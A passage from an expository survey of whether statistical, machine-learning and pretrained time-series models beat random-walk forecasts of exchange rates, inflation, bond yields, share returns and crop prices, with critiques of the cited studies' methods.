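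Agyekum, Agyemang and colleagues (2026) tested more flexible methods in *Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle*. They forecast the monthly exchange rate between the Canadian and US dollars one month ahead, using an expanding window that began with 95 months. They tried linear regression, exponential smoothing and four methods that combine many decision trees. The p-values and statistics below are the published ones, and the paper's formula gives positive values when the model is more accurate.

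| Method | RMSE | Ratio to random walk | Published statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.0158 | 1.00 | | |
| Linear regression | 0.0197 | 1.25 | +3.06 | 0.007 |
| Random forest | 0.0202 | 1.28 | −2.49 | 0.023 |
| AdaBoost | 0.0225 | 1.42 | −2.42 | 0.027 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.0228 | 1.44 | −1.80 | 0.090 |
| XGBoost | 0.0235 | 1.49 | −2.09 | 0.052 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.0308 | 1.95 | −2.64 | 0.017 |

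Agyekum and colleagues report that linear regression was the only method to outperform the random walk significantly, but their own RMSEs rule this out. The average squared-error differential, random walk minus regression, is $0.0158^2 - 0.0197^2$, or about −0.00014, so the Diebold-Mariano statistic cannot be positive. The regression's MAE was also 37% higher than the random walk's. The most likely explanation is a lost minus sign, in which case the regression was worse than the random walk, and by the most statistically significant difference in the paper.

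The evaluation sample has only 18 forecasts, from December 2024 to May 2026. With so few forecasts, a method that truly cut the mean squared error by 10% would have an expected Diebold-Mariano statistic of about 0.7, so the study had little chance of detecting a realistic gain.

Estimation error explains part of the regression's loss. The regression's longest lag is 12 months, which left 83 usable observations at the first origin to estimate about 14 distinct coefficients. By the usual approximation, estimating that many coefficients from 83 observations adds around 15% to the mean squared error. The actual increase was 55%, but 18 forecasts are too few to determine what caused the rest.

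All six methods lost to the no-change forecast, even though it was also easier to beat than it should have been. It used monthly averages of daily rates, and the month's last daily rate would have made a stronger forecast.

### Inflation and output growth

Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian published the best-known comparison for US inflation in 2001. Their naive forecast was that inflation over the next year would equal inflation over the past year. None of their forecasts from Phillips curves, which relate inflation to unemployment, was more accurate than this naive forecast over the 15 years they studied.

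James Stock and Mark Watson explained this result in 2007 with a model in which inflation has a slow-moving trend and temporary noise. It implies that the change in quarterly inflation, $\pi_t$, is

$$\pi_t - \pi_{t-1} = a_t - \theta a_{t-1}$$

where $a_t$ is an unpredictable shock and $\theta$ is the fraction of it that disappears in the next quarter. With $\theta = 0$ inflation is a random walk. For any other value, the no-change forecast has a mean squared error $1 + \theta^2$ times that of the best forecast based on past inflation. Stock and Watson estimated $\theta$ at 0.275 for 1960 to 1983 and 0.656 for 1984 to 2004, using the price index for national output. These estimates imply the following mean squared errors one quarter ahead, relative to the best forecast.

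| Forecast for next quarter | 1960–1983 | 1984–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation in the latest quarter | 1.08 | 1.43 |
| Average inflation over the last four quarters | 1.33 | 1.04 |

Before 1984 the trend in inflation moved a lot, so the latest quarter's figure forecast better than the average of the last four quarters. After 1984 the trend was steadier and much of each quarter's movement was noise, so the four-quarter average came within 4% of the best forecast. Atkeson and Ohanian used this average as their benchmark, which left the Phillips curve little room for improvement in the period they examined. A paper that reports beating "the random walk" for inflation since 1984 may have beaten only the latest quarter's figure, which is much easier to beat than the four-quarter average.

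The standard deviation of the shocks also fell, from 1.26 to 0.75 percentage points. Errors in forecasting inflation therefore became smaller, but it became harder to improve on a well-chosen naive forecast.

Forecasters have had more success against the no-change forecast of output growth. From 1985 to 2007, the RMSE of the Survey of Professional Forecasters was 0.68 to 0.77 times that of the no-change forecast at the horizons shown earlier, measured against first releases. The survey's clearest advantage is in the current quarter, when participants have already seen some monthly data. Beyond that quarter, its RMSE was close to that of simple autoregressions. The survey's record after 2007 is less certain, because tests on the 2007 to 2016 nowcasts disagreed and Demetrescu and colleagues found that its gains came mainly in recessions.

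### Equal point forecasts, different densities

A model can have the same RMSE as its benchmark and a much better log predictive likelihood if it tracks changes in volatility. Suppose two forecasters used the best point forecast of inflation in every quarter from 1984 to 2004, with normal densities. By Stock and Watson's estimates, the correct standard deviation was 0.75, down from 1.26 in the earlier period. If one forecaster used 0.75 and the other kept 1.26, their RMSEs would be identical, but the first would have a log predictive likelihood about 0.20 higher per quarter on average.

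Their RMSE ratio is exactly 1. The second forecaster's average log predictive likelihood is higher by

$$\log\frac{1.261}{0.753} + \frac{0.753^2}{2 \times 1.261^2} - \frac{1}{2} = 0.194$$

so the density at the outcome is 21% higher on geometric average. Over 84 quarters the expected Diebold-Mariano statistic for the log score is about 3.9. This is an upper limit on the gain from tracking volatility here, since a forecaster who kept re-estimating a constant variance would gradually have noticed the calmer data.

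Actual forecasts have produced gains of a similar size. When Lerch and colleagues compared autoregressions of US output growth, letting the coefficients and variance change over time raised the average log predictive likelihood by 0.21 one quarter ahead. If that gain came entirely from better point forecasts with suitably scaled densities, the RMSE would have to be 19% lower. Two autoregressions of the same series seldom differ that much in RMSE, so the changing variance probably accounts for most of the gain.

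In 2015, Todd Clark and Francesco Ravazzolo also found that, for several US series, letting volatility change over time improved point forecasts somewhat and density forecasts more. Such gains matter to a central bank or an investor who needs to know the risks. They do not show that the model predicts the direction of the series any better, and a random walk with the same changing variance might forecast just as well.

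### Government bond yields

Liu and Cheng (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Recovery of Omitted Factors from Forecast Residuals*, report some of the strongest recent results against a random walk. They forecast US Treasury yields at 15 maturities one month ahead, from February 2016 to August 2025, with 115 forecasts per maturity. They use end-of-month yields, which avoids the averaging problem, and a rolling 60-month estimation window.

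The study tested a factor model and a random forest. The factor model summarises the yield curve by its level, slope and curvature and combines these with the main common movements in 111 economic and financial indicators. The random forest averages many decision trees and uses the same indicators along with past yields. The study ran the factor model with one to ten common movements and the forest with ten random seeds. The table gives Diebold-Mariano statistics for squared error, with the published signs reversed so that positive values favour the factor model or the forest over the random walk.

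| Maturity | Random forest, median | Random forest, range over seeds | Factor model, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | −1.26 | −2.00 to 1.04 | −2.27 |
| 1 year | −0.20 | −0.83 to 4.14 | −0.43 |
| 2 years | 3.20 | 0.86 to 4.16 | −2.96 |
| 5 years | 4.18 | 2.26 to 5.90 | −2.95 |
| 10 years | 4.88 | 3.23 to 5.50 | −3.27 |
| 30 years | 4.36 | 3.58 to 6.19 | −4.24 |

The forest beat the random walk significantly with every seed at maturities of four years and more, while the factor model lost significantly at most maturities. At one year, one of the ten seeds gave a statistic of 4.14 although the median was slightly negative, so running only that seed would have suggested a strong result.

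The forest's gains at long maturities are too large for multiple testing to explain, but they are also suspiciously large. If the forecasts were the true expected values and all the series were normal, a statistic of 4.88 on 115 independent forecasts would require the forest to explain about 59% of the variance of monthly changes in the ten-year yield. If each forecast were instead only a small fraction of the expected change, the forest's predictors would still have to be able to explain about 26%. Monthly yield changes are usually far harder to predict than that.

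The paper's description of the training window suggests a possible explanation. The window runs up to and including the forecast origin, t, and the forest learns from pairs of predictors at month s and yields at month s + 1, so the last pair contains the yields of month t + 1, the month being forecast. The code may handle this correctly and the formula may just be imprecise, but if the code follows the formula, the forest was trained on the yields it was supposed to forecast. Dropping the last pair and rerunning the test would settle the question. Until someone does so, the result is weak evidence that bond yields are predictable.

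### Share indices

The S&P 500 study by Sitaula and Opitz was more careful, and in its main test, described earlier, two averages of neural networks failed to beat the last closing price. Before that test, Sitaula and Opitz compared 24 network designs and five linear regressions over the same 966 days, from September 2021 to July 2025. They trained each network design 30 times from different random starting points.

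None of the 29 models had a lower average RMSE than the no-change forecast, which uses the last closing price and had an RMSE of 53.16 index points. The best model, a recurrent network with three layers, averaged 53.97, and the linear regressions ranged from 54.63 to 55.19. The networks did worse than the no-change forecast despite a slight advantage, since the designs for the final test were picked by their accuracy on the same evaluation sample.

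Among 180 runs of the single-layer recurrent networks, the lowest RMSE was 52.99, just below the benchmark, but the average RMSEs for those designs were between 56.16 and 58.79. Reporting only the best run would have made it easy to claim an improvement on the benchmark.

### Pretrained time-series models

Since 2023, technology companies and universities have released neural networks trained on large collections of time series from many fields, such as retail sales, web traffic and energy use. Examples include Amazon's Chronos, Google's TimesFM and Salesforce's Moirai. Chronos assigns each number in a series to one of a fixed set of bins and predicts the next bin, much as a language model predicts the next word. Forecasters can apply these models to a new series without further training, which the developers call zero-shot forecasting.

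This gives pretrained models one of the random walk's advantages, since they have no coefficients to estimate on the short series being forecast. A network trained from scratch has to learn thousands of weights from, for example, 200 monthly prices. It is unclear whether patterns learned from other series help forecast a new one. In Brini's volatility comparison, described earlier, the best pretrained model beat a standard regression by only 1.6%.

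#### Five US shares

Noguer i Alonso and Franklin applied six pretrained models and five locally trained networks to the daily returns of Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, JPMorgan and Meta. They forecast 20 business days ahead from each of ten origins between August 2024 and February 2026, and scored the forecasts by absolute error. A random walk in the share price implies a return forecast of zero.

They repeated the exercise for simple returns and for log returns, making ten tasks in all. A pretrained model ranked first in eight of them, but in six of the ten tasks the top-ranked model was less accurate than the forecast of zero. One-sided Diebold-Mariano tests with the Harvey-Leybourne-Newbold correction showed a significant gain in two cases, Chronos on Amazon and Moirai-2.0 on Alphabet, both with a p-value of 0.0421.

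The paper reports these p-values as uncorrected. Its results table has ten tests, so a Bonferroni correction raises both to 0.42. Even that correction is lenient, because five of the tests, including the two that were significant before correction, are of models that had already ranked first among the 11 tried on the same share.

The paper measures accuracy by a skill score, one minus the ratio of the model's MAE to the random walk's. Simple and log returns are almost identical for daily data (a 2% rise is a simple return of 0.0200 and a log return of 0.0198), so a model should score nearly the same on both. The published scores often differ widely, which is a more basic problem with the results.

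| Share and model | MAE, simple returns | Skill, simple returns | MAE, log returns | Skill, log returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Chronos | 0.0129 | 0.086 | 0.0155 | 0.001 |
| Amazon, TimesFM-2.5 | 0.0131 | 0.072 | 0.0155 | −0.004 |
| Alphabet, Chronos | 0.0103 | 0.195 | 0.0141 | −0.042 |
| Alphabet, Moirai-2.0 | 0.0099 | 0.229 | 0.0099 | 0.228 |

Chronos's significant gain on Amazon, the 8.6% in the first row, disappears when the returns are in logs. Scores also conflict within a single table. For Apple's simple returns, TimesFM-2.5 has a lower MAE than Chronos (0.0104 against 0.0121) but a worse skill score (−0.032 against 0.007). For both scores to be right, the random walk's MAE would have to be 0.0101 in the TimesFM-2.5 row and 0.0122 in the Chronos row. The most likely cause is that the models were scored on different dates.

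Moirai-2.0's result on Alphabet is consistent across the two tables but hard to believe. If the error distribution keeps the same shape, a 22.9% cut in MAE is equivalent to an out-of-sample R-squared of about 41%, when even 1% is good for daily returns. Elsewhere, the paper describes its skill scores as around 0.1%. The study therefore provides no reliable evidence that pretrained models can forecast share returns.

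#### Four crops

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Promise of Time-Series Foundation Models for Agricultural Forecasting*, compared five pretrained models with 12 other methods, including the no-change forecast, on the monthly prices that US farmers receive for corn, soybeans, wheat and cotton. For each crop they forecast prices for 16 successive marketing years, the last ending in 2025, predicting all 12 months before each year began. The five pretrained models took the top five places, and the no-change forecast came sixth, ahead of every neural network trained from scratch.

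The best model was Time-MoE, which was trained on more than 300 billion data points. Its average RMSE was 0.784, 8% lower than the no-change forecast's 0.849. The prices are monthly averages, which weakens the benchmark. Over horizons of one to 12 months, this could account for at most about 2.5% of the no-change forecast's RMSE, so averaging alone cannot explain the gain.

Averages across crops can be misleading because soybeans cost several dollars a bushel more than corn, and cotton is priced in dollars per pound. The table gives the ratio of each model's MAE to that of the no-change forecast.

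| Crop | Time-MoE | TimesFM 2.5 | Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Soybeans | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Wheat | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Cotton | 0.98 | 1.04 | 1.15 |
| Ratio of average MAEs, in dollars | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Geometric mean of the four ratios | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Chronos seems to be 5% better than the no-change forecast when errors are measured in dollars, but the two tie by the geometric mean. Soybeans have the largest dollar errors, so Chronos's success with them outweighs its failure with cotton in the dollar comparison. Time-MoE is about 9% better than the no-change forecast by the geometric mean and beats it in all four crops, so its gain does not depend on the units.

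Wang and Zhang also used Diebold-Mariano tests to compare the pretrained models with the other methods. The pretrained models won 59 of 60 comparisons, 49 of them significantly at the 5% level. Only five of the 60 were against the no-change forecast, and the pretrained models' one failure to win was among these, when Chronos was compared with that forecast. Another twenty were against networks trained from scratch, which forecast poorly here.

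The tests probably overstate the significance of the wins. They pool about 768 monthly errors from only 16 years. The 12 forecasts for a year share an origin, and a drought or trade dispute can move several crops at once, so the errors can be correlated. A safer procedure would average the scaled loss differentials over crops and months within each year and then test the 16 averages. The tests also use absolute percentage error, which favours forecasts that are too low.

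A second comparison was between the models and forecasts that the US Department of Agriculture derives from futures prices. The target was each crop's average price over the marketing year, from 2017 to 2024, excluding 2020. Time-MoE's MAE was 55% below the department's for wheat and 18.5% below for corn. TimesFM was 6.9% better than the department on soybeans, and every model was much worse than the department on cotton.

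The large gain on wheat owes as much to a weak benchmark as to the model. The no-change forecast also beat the department's wheat forecast, by 27%, as did most of the 17 methods. The corn and soybean figures come from picking the best of the 17 methods after seeing the results, with seven observations for each crop, and neither gain is significant. The wheat gain is significant at the 5% level, but it also rests on seven observations. Leaving out 2020 because of the pandemic is defensible, though a table with and without that year would have been more informative.

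#### When the training data overlap the test

The five pretrained models in the crop study date from 2024 and 2025, while the test years begin in 2009. Most of the outcomes were therefore public before the developers assembled the training data, and that data may include the same prices or closely related ones. This is the risk of parametric leakage described earlier.

Wang and Zhang tested for memorisation by generating 400 artificial price series that had statistical properties like those of the real ones but that no model could have seen before. The pretrained models Chronos-2, Moirai-2 and TimesFM still took the top three places, which is good evidence that they can forecast series of this kind. Time-MoE, the best model on real prices, was not among them. The test can't show whether Time-MoE's extra accuracy on real prices came from memorisation or from something that the artificial series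 lack.

In the shares study, the risk that training data overlap with the test period differs by model. Chronos appeared in March 2024, five months before the test period, so overlap cannot explain its result on Amazon. Moirai-2.0 appeared in November 2025, about 15 months into the 18-month test period, so its training data could include part of that period. Chen and colleagues trained models on later stock returns and found that overlap does not always improve accuracy. But researchers cannot assume that overlap is harmless, and if a model's training data are undisclosed, the only safe evaluation sample starts after its release.
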